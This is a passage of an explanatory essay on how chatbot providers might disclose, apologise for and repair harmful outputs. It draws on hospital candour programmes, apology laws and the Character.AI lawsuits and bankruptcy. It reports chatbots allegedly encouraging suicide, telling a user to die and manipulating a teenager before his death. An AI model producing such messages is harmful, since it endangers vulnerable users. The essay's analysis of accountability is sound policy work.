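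The first conversation can be short because little is known yet. According to AHRQ's *Module 5*, a trained staff member tells the patient that the hospital will investigate, share its findings, and talk with them again. If nobody can answer one of the patient's questions, the staff member should say so and explain how the hospital will find out. This avoids the common excuse that the hospital must stay silent until the investigation is finished.

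AHRQ also provides a checklist for these conversations, which staff rehearse with a colleague beforehand. They ask what the patient already understands, identify the event early, and apologise early. They explain what is known about the cause, without speculating, and what the event means for the patient's health. If the harm was preventable, they add what should have happened and what the hospital will do differently. They must also avoid blaming other people or "the system". An AI company could easily break that last rule by blaming "the model", which the company itself released.

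Every patient harmed by a hospital should get an explanation and an apology, but compensation depends on the case. AHRQ's *Module 7* leaves that decision to each hospital and notes that some patients don't want money. Many patients want to help prevent the same harm to others, and some hospitals let them take part in the investigation.

Involving families in an investigation can add to their distress even when the process is well meant, according to British research cited in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (Benjamin and Gallagher, 2026). Benjamin and Gallagher also write that few organisations carry out these programmes reliably. AHRQ wants one person to coordinate what everyone tells the family so that staff stay "on message". This could prevent contradictions, but it could also turn into public relations.

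### What happened to claims in Michigan

Hospital managers have long feared that disclosing harm will bring lawsuits. Only 2% to 3% of injured patients ever ask for compensation, according to a 2019 Jotwell review by the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom. If disclosure prompted even a small share of the others to claim, costs could rise steeply.

The University of Michigan Health System was among the first to test this fear. From July 2001, it investigated each claim, admitted fault and offered compensation if it found an error, and otherwise explained its reasons and defended itself. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from before and after the change, between 1995 and 2007.

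| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month, per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month, per 100,000 patient visits and hospital stays | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |
| Average cost of a lawsuit | $405,921 | $228,308 |

Legal expenses and payments to patients both fell by about 60% relative to the health system's revenue. Some recent claims were still open when the study ended and could have become lawsuits later. Even if all of them had, the health system would have faced about 23 lawsuits a year after the change, compared with 39 before it.

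However, a before-and-after comparison can't show that the programme caused the fall. A 1994 Michigan law capped some damages and required patients to give six months' notice before suing, and claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. The hospital was also working to make care safer, so fewer patients may have been injured. Kachalia and colleagues had no similar hospital without a programme to compare with, so they used forecasts that the health system's actuaries had based partly on its earlier claims. Costs were about 39% below the forecast, but the forecast could not fully account for the other changes.

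The study also measured what the hospital paid, not whether patients were better off. Paid claims fell from about 53 a year to 32. Perhaps there were fewer errors, or patients were satisfied with an honest explanation, but some may have accepted an apology when they should also have received money. An AI company with a similar programme shouldn't treat a fall in claims as proof that it treats people fairly.

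### The comparison in Massachusetts

*Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) is a later study with the comparison group that Michigan lacked. It compared trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that introduced a programme in late 2012 with trends at similar hospitals that had not. New claims fell at some of the four while staying flat at the comparison hospitals, and legal defence costs also improved at some. The programme made no significant difference to the other outcomes, including how long claims took to resolve, and no hospital's liability trends got worse.

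These results are much more modest than Michigan's and probably closer to what another organisation should expect. They are good evidence that honesty will not ruin a hospital, but weaker evidence that it will save money. The comparison is imperfect because the hospitals were not randomly assigned to the programme, and those that adopted it may have been better managed to begin with.

*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017) looked at individual cases from the programme's early years. In 91% of them, the patient did not qualify for compensation. The median payment was $75,000, and only 5% of all cases led to a claim or lawsuit. Most of the work was therefore finding out what had happened and explaining it. This should reassure a chatbot provider that is afraid to investigate because it might have to pay, although its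 own share of serious cases could be higher.

It remains unclear whether such programmes prevent later injuries. Thomas Gallagher, who studies them at the University of Washington, called the link to patient safety "largely theoretical" in 2018. *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths* (Hickson, Boothman and colleagues, 2025) argues that investigations are more likely to reveal dangers when litigation does not delay them. This is plausible because a hospital preparing its defence has little reason to look for its own mistakes, although a hospital that finds a danger may still fail to fix it.

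### England's duty of candour

English law requires health services to tell patients when care has harmed them. This statutory duty of candour has applied to National Health Service (NHS) trusts since 2014 and to other health and social care organisations since 2015. It followed a public inquiry into Mid Staffordshire, an NHS trust where poor care had led to preventable deaths and managers had avoided admitting it. The Care Quality Commission (CQC) enforces the duty and can prosecute organisations that break it.

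Under CQC's *Regulation 20* (2022), the detailed requirements apply when something unintended or unexpected happens during regulated care and a health professional reasonably thinks that it led, or could lead, to death or to harm above a certain level. Psychological harm counts if it lasts, or is likely to last, at least 28 days. In one of CQC's examples, a woman did not receive enough anaesthetic during a caesarean and then had severe anxiety and depression for more than 28 days.

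The full procedure applies even when nobody is at fault. In another example, a dentist wears latex gloves to examine a child with an unknown latex allergy, and the child needs hospital treatment. The dentist did nothing wrong, but the practice must still follow the procedure.

The organisation must tell the patient what happened, in person and as soon as it reasonably can. It must give a true account of everything it knows so far, explain what further enquiries it plans, apologise, and offer reasonable support, such as an interpreter or details of mental health services. It must then put the account and apology in writing and send the results of the enquiries. If the patient has died or cannot make the decision, it must tell someone who can lawfully act for them.

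The regulation defines an apology as "an expression of sorrow or regret". CQC tells organisations that apologising is not an admission of liability, and that people often take legal action because they did not receive a timely apology. Under section 2 of the Compensation Act 2006, an apology in England and Wales is not by itself an admission of negligence. This rule also applies outside medicine, so an AI company could rely on it too.

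### How well hospitals follow the duty

*Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (Department of Health and Social Care, 2024) reports on 261 responses. Only 23% of respondents thought organisations complied correctly with the duty after an incident. The figure was 39% among health and care professionals and 4%, or about two people, among patients. None of the family members agreed.

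These figures can't show how often hospitals comply, because people with a grievance are more likely to respond. DHSC warns against applying them to the whole population. The professionals' answers are still informative, since professionals have less reason than patients to be harsh. Respondents described staff who feared that an apology would count as admitting liability, and template letters that seemed impersonal. Chatbot providers would be especially tempted to send such letters because their own products can write sympathetic ones in seconds.

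Other reviewers reached similar conclusions. *Broken trust*, by England's health ombudsman (PHSO), found that apologies were often still not good enough nearly a decade after the duty began. Bill Kirkup, who has led several inquiries into NHS failures, said the duty was "not working", according to PoliticsHome. The patient charity AvMA still praises the duty as a step change, but when it published *Duty of candour* it was waiting for the outcome of the government's review.

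Benjamin and Gallagher worry that legal mandates encourage organisations to tick boxes. American regulators have taken a lighter approach, requiring hospitals to report whether they have a communication-and-resolution programme. But the failures in England do not justify relying on goodwill. If hospitals with trained professionals often fall short even under threat of prosecution, a software company with no such legal duty will probably do worse.

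Candour can also conflict with a good investigation. *The conflict between the safe space and duty of candour in healthcare* (Beaumont, 2026) discusses investigations that offer staff a "safe space" to speak in confidence, and argues that the interests of staff and patients need careful balancing. An engineer may likewise be more willing to admit to ignoring a warning if the admission stays private. A provider could give the user the findings without revealing who told investigators what. If it withheld the findings too, the user would gain nothing from the engineer's honesty.

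### Regret, fault and apology laws

Most American states have apology laws, which stop patients from using some or all of a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Many of these laws protect only expressions of regret, such as "I'm sorry you've had such a terrible time." Some also protect admissions of fault, such as "I'm sorry, I gave you the wrong drug." According to MDedge, Ohio's Supreme Court has ruled that the state's law covers both.

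Legislators passed apology laws hoping that doctors would apologise more and patients would sue less. The evidence is mixed. *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics* summarises a study by Ho and Liu, which found that payments to patients were 13%, or about $32,000, lower in states with an apology law. But the study used a national database of cases that ended in payment, so it couldn't count claims that failed.

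*"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) examined apology laws, which keep a doctor's apology out of court. It used an insurer's records of claims, including those that ended without payment, covering 90% of American doctors in one specialty over eight years. The laws did not reduce lawsuits. Doctors who rarely performed surgery became more likely to be sued, and their average payments rose, while surgeons saw no substantial change. The most likely explanation is that an apology can alert a patient to a mistake they hadn't noticed, and the patient can then look for other evidence.

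These findings are about laws and do not show that apologies themselves fail. Neither study could identify which patients had received an apology, or whether it came with an explanation and an offer of help. The programmes in Michigan and Massachusetts provided all three, and the number of claims there did not rise. Kachalia and colleagues caution that their Michigan results may not apply to hospitals that disclose errors without offering compensation. An AI provider that only apologises therefore can't assume it will get the same results.

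### What California's rule would protect

The Raines are suing OpenAI in California, where it is based. Section 1160 of the state's Evidence Code covers any defendant, not only doctors. It bars the use of an expression of sympathy as evidence of liability if the sympathy is for the pain, suffering or death of someone involved in an accident and is expressed to that person or their family. It does not protect a statement of fault, even one in the same letter.

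So "we are sorry for everything you have been through" would probably be safe, but "our safeguards failed" would not. OpenAI's support team admitted a violation to Viktoria's mother but, as far as the BBC reported, did not express regret.

The section may not cover self-harm, because it defines an accident as an event that causes injury or death and does not result from wilful action by a party to the case. A survivor who wanted to use the company's apology as evidence might have to argue that the injury was their own wilful act, which could weaken the rest of their lawsuit. The definition may also exclude a user who was frightened but unhurt. Another rule, section 1152, prevents people from using a humanitarian offer of money or services to prove liability, so a company could offer to pay for therapy without that offer being used as proof that it was liable.

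If the company expresses sympathy but admits nothing, as a lawyer might advise, it hasn't retracted a message that told someone to die. Admitting that the message was wrong also carries less legal risk for the company than admitting an error would for a hospital. A patient under anaesthetic may never learn of an error unless the surgeon mentions it, whereas the user has already read the message and can show it to a court. It would be riskier to admit that staff had ignored warnings, or that the message caused an injury. The company can correct the message and apologise for it on the first day, and wait for the investigation before commenting on those two points.

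### What carries over to a chatbot provider

A hospital has major advantages over a chatbot provider when it discloses harm. The patient may still be in the building, and staff can examine them and know their name, history and family. A provider may have only an email address, and often can't tell whether the user is safe, or even alive. Doctors also owe their patients a professional duty, and a regulator can end their careers for breaking it, but no regulator can do the same to a software engineer who hides a chatbot's mistake.

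The provider, however, has a far better record of its own part in the incident than a hospital does. Hospital investigators have to piece events together from notes and the memories of staff who may be frightened or ashamed, while a provider that has kept the conversation has every word of it. A hospital also can't repeat an operation to find out what went wrong, but a provider can send the same messages to the same model a few hundred times and count how often the harmful reply comes back.

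| Hospital step | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| Make sure the patient is safe | Only in part. The provider can ask, and offer a call with a trained person |
| Tell the patient in person within about an hour | The speed partly survives, counted from when a reviewer confirms the message. The meeting becomes a written message with the offer of a call |
| Stop the bill | Yes. The provider can pause subscription charges |
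| Investigate and share the findings | Yes. Establishing what the chatbot wrote is easier than in a hospital, though explaining why may be harder |
| Apologise, in conversation and in writing | Yes |
| Assess the injury and offer compensation | With difficulty, because the provider can't examine the user and the cause is often in dispute |
| Change something to prevent a repeat | Yes. One correction to a model can protect everyone who uses it |
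| Support the staff involved | Yes, especially those who read the conversations |

Delay is hard to excuse when the provider already has the transcript. CANDOR allows up to 45 business days, about nine weeks, for a review that includes interviews with doctors and nurses who work shifts. After four months, OpenAI's review of Viktoria's conversation had produced nothing for her family. A provider that can't yet explain the chatbot's reply can say so, as AHRQ advises.

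AI providers shouldn't adopt hospitals' rules on near misses unchanged. If a pharmacist catches a wrong prescription before the patient takes it, the patient is never exposed to the error. A user who has read a harmful output is more like a patient who has swallowed the wrong tablet and has no symptoms yet. Similarly, under English law, the duty of candour for organisations other than NHS trusts also applies when a patient needs treatment to prevent death or injury.

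The English exception for people who can't be reached would also need to change for chatbot providers. If a patient can't be contacted in person or declines to talk, the organisation only has to record its attempts, though the Care Quality Commission still expects it to investigate. A chatbot provider almost never meets its users, so it could use this exception to avoid telling any of them about the harm. It should have to try every address it holds for a user, as well as the chat itself.

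The greatest practical difference is scale. A hospital might disclose a handful of serious injuries in a month, but a fault in a popular chatbot could affect thousands of people at once. Medicine's precedent is the patient recall, in which a hospital finds that a surgeon or test has been unreliable and contacts everyone who might be affected. The CQC says the duty of candour applies to harm discovered through a recall. A chatbot provider could likewise investigate a fault once and send the findings to every user who received the same kind of message, with a personal note about what the chatbot wrote to them.

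CQC also says that when harm involves several organisations, they should investigate together, but each keeps its own duty to the patient. An organisation that discovers harm done elsewhere must inform the one responsible and be open with the patient about what it has found. The same arrangement would suit a start-up whose app runs on another company's model. The start-up would write to the user, the model's builder would help explain the failure, and neither could use the other's investigation as a reason to stay silent.

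## Liability, settlement and bankruptcy: the Character.AI cases

If a provider gives a family no explanation, the family can sue to seek one. Megan Garcia of Florida sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024, eight months after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The two sides agreed to settle before any court decided who was responsible, and the company filed for bankruptcy nine months later.

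### What Garcia alleged

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised the allegations made by Setzer's mother, which it had to assume were true at that early stage. Setzer downloaded the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. According to his mother, he was addicted within a couple of months. He spent more time alone, quit his basketball team and paid $9.99 a month for the premium version. A therapist who knew nothing about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder, and blamed social media.

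In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and told the character he was most attached to that he could come home to her right then. The character allegedly asked him to, and he died soon after.

That exchange contains no word for death, so software that looks for talk of suicide would probably have missed it. The company could also have argued that the character was only continuing a romance. Someone who had read the earlier conversations would have had more evidence to judge it by, as with the last photograph Adam Raine sent to ChatGPT.

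In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) said that her son had spent his last months "being manipulated and sexually groomed by chatbots". Her suit named Character.AI, its two founders and Google. Tech Policy Press lists claims for a defective product, negligence, wrongful death and unfair trade practices, among others. None of the listed claims concerns what Character.AI did for the family after he died.

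### The ruling of May 2025

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, but on 21 May 2025 it let nearly all of the case continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the court dismissed only the claim for intentionally causing emotional distress, because Garcia had not alleged sufficiently outrageous conduct. The ruling did not establish any wrongdoing.

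Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the company had argued that product liability law did not apply because the chatbot was software and not a tangible good. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. Under strict product liability, an injured person must show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) describes the ruling as extending to chatbots reasoning that courts had already applied to social media platforms.

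The court's distinction is hard to apply to a harmful output. A message telling someone to die expresses an idea, but the failure to block it may be a design defect, so a user who sues over the message would do well to focus on the missing safeguard. A complaint that the company stayed silent afterwards probably fits ordinary negligence better, because it is about what the staff did or failed to do.

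The company also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. The court allowed the company to rely on its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared chatbots to video games, which the Supreme Court has held are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. The judge found that the defendants had not explained how a language model's output is similar.

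The free-speech group FIRE called the court's analysis "cursory" on its page about the case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. A company spokesperson told Futurism that the court was not ready to rule on all the company's arguments. Both had a point, because the judge did not decide whether chatbot output is speech, and the later settlement left that question open. Ignoring someone isn't speech, so even if a higher court decides that chatbot output is, a provider would find a free-speech defence harder to use against a claim that it ignored complaints.

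The court also held that Garcia had alleged enough to pursue Google as the maker of a component and as a company that knowingly helped. Character.AI's founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Google later supplied it with computing power and paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to Character.AI's model. Google said that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate". If other courts follow this ruling, the builder of a model may have a legal reason to help when a start-up's app harms someone, and it will often have far more money than the start-up.

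### The settlement and the company's other responses

Court filings on 7 January 2026 revealed that the parties had agreed to settle. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good reason to reopen the case. According to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, the settlement was still pending in late February while lawyers argued over fees. One Orlando firm wanted a share of the fees and said it had not been kept informed about the deal.

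The companies agreed to settle five cases in all. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) names one of the others as Montoya v. Character Technologies, brought by the family of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died by suicide. Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* dates her family's suit and two others to September 2025. The three suits also involved a child who survived a suicide attempt.

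The settlement terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the money paid for one child's treatment or whether the families received a full explanation in private. Other users gained nothing directly. OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* notes that there is no settlement fund or claim form.

Confidentiality can help a family that doesn't want strangers reading a child's messages. The parties could keep the messages and even the sum paid private, while publishing what the company learned about why its safeguards failed. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act gives some support to this approach, because it voids any part of a contract that conceals a public hazard, including a product that has caused injury and is likely to cause more. But a court might not regard a chatbot as such a hazard, especially if the company has since changed it.

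After Garcia sued, Character.AI posted on X that it was heartbroken by the loss of a user and offered condolences to the family. After the Peralta family sued over another death, a spokesperson offered them sympathy. The company did not acknowledge in either statement that a chatbot's message had been wrong, perhaps because American apology laws mostly protect expressions of sympathy better than admissions of fault.

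The company also changed the app. It added pop-ups that direct users to mental health resources, and in October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). Teenagers could still make stories and videos. The company called these "extraordinary steps" and said they were more conservative than those of its peers (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). That description was fair, since the company gave up part of its business, but ending the chats did not retract what characters had already told teenagers.

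### Warning someone after the sale

Garcia and the Peraltas sued over deaths. A user who is still alive after receiving a harmful output would need a legal rule about what the company must do next. The closest American rules are in the Restatements, summaries of the law published by the American Law Institute, a group of judges, lawyers and professors. Courts often follow the Restatements but don't have to.

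The post-sale duty to warn requires a seller to tell customers about a danger it learns of after the sale. The Restatement on product liability imposes the duty if a reasonable seller would give the warning, and sets four conditions.

| Condition | How it applies to the user |
|---|---|
| The seller knows, or should know, of a substantial risk | Met if the user complained or a reviewer confirmed the message. Arguable if software flagged it and nobody looked |
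| The seller can identify the people at risk and reasonably assume that they are unaware of it | The account identifies the user. The company will dispute whether the user is unaware |
| The seller can reach them with a warning they can act on | Usually, through the chat or by email |
| The risk justifies the effort | Very probably, because someone could die and a message costs little |

A user can read a chatbot's message without knowing that it came from a fault, just as a driver may notice that the brakes feel soft without knowing that the manufacturer has found a defect. A suicidal user may take the message as an honest judgement about their life. It would be reasonable to treat that user as unaware of the risk, which would weaken the company's best defence, that the user has already read the message and there is nothing left to warn them about.

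Not every state accepts this duty, and a provider could still argue that its chatbot is a service rather than a product. A user who never gets the warning but recovers anyway has no injury to sue over, so the rule encourages the company to warn users only by making a later lawsuit more likely if it doesn't.

### Helping someone you have endangered

Another Restatement contains the legal version of the dog owner's duty. Someone whose conduct creates a continuing risk of physical harm, of a kind characteristic of that conduct, must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce the harm, even if they were not at fault.

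The rule fits a harmful output well. The chatbot's message may keep endangering the user for days, and self-harm is a foreseeable result of a message that encourages it. Once the company knew about the message, reasonable care would require it at least to retract the message and offer crisis help. The rule would not clearly require an apology or an explanation, since neither is always necessary to prevent an injury.

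A provider would probably rely on the traditional view that suicide is the person's own act and so breaks the legal link between an earlier wrong and the death. Courts have made exceptions, for instance where the defendant had custody of the person or had caused the mental state that led to the suicide. The defence seems weak when the chatbot encouraged the suicide, because the company would then escape liability for a danger it had created. It is stronger where the chatbot only failed to offer a helpline and someone else had driven the user to despair.

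Proving that the company knew can also be a problem. A user can do so easily with a copy of a complaint, but if only software detected the risk, the user may have to sue for the company's internal records, which is too slow to get the user help that night.

### Using later fixes as evidence

American law largely removes one excuse for not making a chatbot safer, the common worry among companies that an improvement will look like an admission. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a claimant from using a later safety measure to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. If Garcia's case had gone to trial in federal court, her lawyers could not have used the end of teenage chat to prove that the earlier app was defective. They could have used it for other purposes, such as rebutting a claim by the company that excluding teenagers was impossible.

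When the user is still alive, the rule protects the company if it retrains the model or adds a filter, but it gives much less protection to a letter to the user. The part of the letter that announces a fix may be covered, but a sentence such as "our staff saw the warning and did nothing" is an admission, and courts have often allowed claimants to use a company's own investigation of an accident. A cautious lawyer's safest course is therefore to have the company fix the fault and explain nothing, which helps future users but not the affected one.

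California's rule against using later fixes as evidence is also narrower. The state's Supreme Court decided in 1974, in Ault v. International Harvester, that the rule does not apply to strict product liability. The coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI are in California's courts, so a fix could matter more as evidence there than in a federal case.

Even so, silence also carries legal risks. If the user later comes to harm, their lawyers can ask why the company fixed its model but never told the one person it knew had received the message. Promptly sending that person a correction would be the company's best evidence of reasonable care.

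### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law written mainly with physical goods in mind. The directive expressly treats software as a product, which settles the first point that Character Technologies disputed in Florida. Each member state has to put the directive into its own law.

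Viktoria received ChatGPT's messages in Poland in July 2025, which would be too early for her to benefit. The date may be hard to apply to chatbots because companies change them so often. A model released in 2027 should be covered, and a major update could make an older chatbot count as a new product, but lawyers will doubtless argue about whether minor updates do too.

People can claim for psychological injury if it is "medically recognised". Someone who developed a depressive illness after a conversation might qualify, while someone like Vidhay Reddy, whose heart raced when he read Gemini's message, probably would not. A person with an existing illness would need evidence that the chatbot made it worse. Viktoria's account and her doctors' notes might provide some.

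The directive's rules on evidence could help claimants most. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the company doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, when the science is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

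A family with a transcript in which a chatbot encourages suicide should be able to make a plausible case. It could then ask for the company's flags, staff notes and test results, which are much of what OpenAI's promised review should have given Viktoria's family. But it would have to claim compensation to get them, so a user who was frightened, recovered and only wants to know what happened has no right to an explanation under the directive.

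Providers have one promising defence. They might claim that a chatbot's harmful outputs are just bad information, which the directive's introductory text says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court held that bad advice in a column did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a skin reaction.

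The comparison between a newspaper and a chatbot is weak. The newspaper printed a columnist's words, and its paper and ink worked as intended. Chatbot software produces the sentences itself, so a sentence that tells a suicidal person to die is a malfunction of the product. No court has yet applied the new directive to this question, so a provider could still win with this argument.

EU law also treats later fixes differently from Rule 407. A court may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, but it may not find the product defective solely because the company later released a better version. The directive can make a company liable for failing to supply a safety update within its control, but it does not require the company to write to a person who has received a harmful output.

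### The bankruptcy: what Character.AI told its users

Character Technologies filed in Delaware on 12 October 2026 for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". It had assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report in Egypt Independent.

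Lawsuits were one cause among several. The app was also expensive to run and faced competition from ChatGPT and Gemini. This one case does not show that holding providers responsible will bankrupt them, or that a financially healthy company could not have paid the families.

On the day of the filing, the company told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would keep the app open while it looked for a buyer and close it if none appeared. Subscriptions and billing would continue as before, and users could delete their accounts or export their data. The post linked to support resources but had no advice for anyone who might have a claim against the company.

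The post could have used one more sentence to tell that person what they most needed to know, which was to export the conversation before deleting anything. A user who heard that the company was selling itself and deleted the account in alarm might have destroyed the only evidence of what the chatbot had written.

The company's next announcement, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), was much harder to follow. Published on 5 November, it reproduced a court notice of the company's plan to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims. Anyone who objected had to file in writing with a court in Wilmington by 4 p.m. on 18 November and serve the objection on several sets of lawyers. Users had 13 days to do this, if they read the company's blog. It is unrealistic to expect that of a teenager, or of anyone in a suicidal crisis.

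### What happens to the chats

The company's proposed sale covered conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, about 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It also included internet addresses and the risk scores the company had given to users it had flagged (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia asked the court to reject the terms. They pointed out that the company had promised users in its privacy policy, "we do not sell personal information" (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Character.AI Chat Sale*).

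The states had already proposed nine conditions for any buyer of the platform. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page form of contract the company filed in November. The court did order the appointment of an independent privacy ombudsman, according to Cedar News' *Bankruptcy court appoints privacy watchdog to review proposed Character.AI sale* (2026).

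The company answered part of the objection in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), where it denied that it was selling user data to a data buyer. It said the chats would transfer so that existing users could keep using them, and that the accounts of users under 18 would not transfer.

This is an improvement, but it seems to leave out people who have since become adults. The states had objected to the sale of any chats "created when they were minors", but the company excluded only the accounts of current minors. A 19-year-old's chats from age 16 might therefore go to the buyer. The announcement also does not cover what will happen to the excluded accounts. If the company deletes them, it will protect the teenagers' privacy but may destroy the only record of a harmful output.

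Privacy and repair conflict most sharply over the risk scores. The states are right to resist a new owner using them for advertising, but the scores also identify the people whose conversations most need checking. A neutral custodian, such as a court-appointed expert bound by confidentiality, could keep the scores and the under-18 chats from the buyer, look for harmful outputs, and let users collect their own records.

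### How the sale ended

Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the app, the brand and the models at auction on 1 December. Hong reports that the company was incorporated the day before Character.AI picked it as the first bidder. It originally offered $10 million in cash, and its winning bid was worth more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of that was cash. Character.AI asked the court to keep the buyer's financial backer confidential, but *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026) identifies the backer as a fund run by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

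Disney won a separate, permanent licence to some of the technology for $20 million. It had also hired some of Character.AI's former employees, including its former chief executive, Karandeep Anand, and agreed to have them keep the app running during the bankruptcy. Some of the people best able to explain an old harmful output may now work for Disney. Neither sale is final, and the court has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December 2026. Character.AI expects to complete both around the end of that month.

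### Where later claimants stand

A Chapter 11 filing pauses most lawsuits against the company. People who say it owes them money normally have to submit a claim by a deadline called the bar date. Troutman Pepper (2023) warns that a claim filed even a few minutes late can fail. Secured lenders and the lawyers and bankers running the case are usually paid before injured users, who share what is left with the other creditors. The two sales should bring in about $45 million in cash before any of these payments.

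The families who settled in January are safe if they were paid in full before October. Any still owed money then may have become creditors too, although Google was also a party to the agreement and is in no danger of bankruptcy.

In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers Delaware ruled, in a case about the retailer Grossman's, that a person can have a claim as soon as a product exposes them to danger, even if the injury appears years later. A user who read a harmful message in September 2026 but has not yet been harmed might therefore have to file a claim before any injury occurs or lose the right to make one.

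Asbestos cases raised the same problem, because people can fall ill decades after breathing the dust. In *Energy Future Holdings Corp*, a bankrupt power company sought a deadline for potential asbestos claimants to file claims, and several injury law firms objected. Courts have sometimes appointed a representative for people who do not yet know they will need compensation. Users of a bankrupt chatbot company could also benefit from one, since nobody else at the hearing has a reason to argue for them.

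The buyer's "free and clear" purchase would normally block these users from suing it over the old company's conduct, but the General Motors bankruptcy suggests a limit to that protection. General Motors sold its business free and clear in 2009 without telling drivers about a dangerous ignition switch. In 2016 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that the sale could not bar many of those drivers' claims, because the old company had known or should have known about the defect and had not given them proper notice.

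A user with a high risk score and an unanswered complaint could make a similar argument, although that ruling does not bind a Delaware court and a message in a chat log is less obvious than a faulty switch in millions of cars. The buyer therefore has a selfish reason to find such users and write to them, since a letter could protect it from a later lawsuit. The same letter could also retract the harmful message and offer help.

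### Insurance or a fund

Because a company can go bankrupt, it is important to set money aside for users' claims before it fails. One way is to require liability insurance, which can still pay when the company can't. However, some insurers have moved to exclude AI from their ordinary business policies, and a start-up with a record of suicides among its users may not find cover at a price it can afford. Investors could take that as a warning, but users would have no insurance to compensate them if the company failed.

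Ordinary liability insurance can also hinder repair. Policies often forbid a company to admit fault or make a payment without the insurer's consent, so an employee who wants to apologise on the first day may have to wait. Hospitals in the CANDOR programme deal with this by telling their insurer within 72 hours. Cyber insurance is a better model because it often covers customer notification after a data breach as well as lawsuits. A policy for chatbots could similarly pay for reviewers, correction letters and crisis counsellors.

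The alternative is a fund like the one that compensates people in the United States for rare vaccine injuries. It is financed by a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. People can claim without proving that a manufacturer was at fault, but they still have to connect the injury to the vaccine. A chatbot's link to a suicide is often harder to establish, and a fund that paid large sums for every death after a conversation with a chatbot would soon face the same disputes as the courts.

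A fund for the cheaper parts of repair would be much simpler. Character.AI confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm in three months of 2025, or about 2,570 a year at that rate. Sending each person seven careful messages, at ten minutes a message, would take about 3,000 hours a year, or one and a half full-time staff. If each employee cost $100,000 a year, two years of follow-up would cost about $300,000, less than the $350,000 Smirks and Pangs would receive under the proposed sale agreement for losing the auction.

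This estimate leaves out phone calls, therapy and the search for people who never reported anything. Even if the true cost were five times higher, a bankruptcy court could plausibly set aside enough money from a sale of this size to cover it. Compensation for deaths and serious injuries would be far larger.

The fund's rules would matter as much as its size. In the bankruptcy of the Boy Scouts of America, survivors of sexual abuse could choose a quick payment of $3,500. Stretto's *Irrevocable by Design* (2026) describes how two of them later asked to undo that choice and a federal appeals court refused in July 2026. Someone recovering from a suicidal crisis should have time to decide, and preferably a lawyer, before giving up a larger claim. They should never have to give up that claim in exchange for an apology or a call from a counsellor.

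### Remedies other than money

Lawyers have begun to ask what else a court could order. Tech Justice Law, which has brought several of the suits against OpenAI, published *Designing Technology Remedies* on this question in May 2026. Most lawsuits by states so far seek more familiar remedies. Kentucky's suit against Character Technologies seeks a permanent injunction, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. An injunction could make the app safer, but the penalties would normally go to the state rather than to users.

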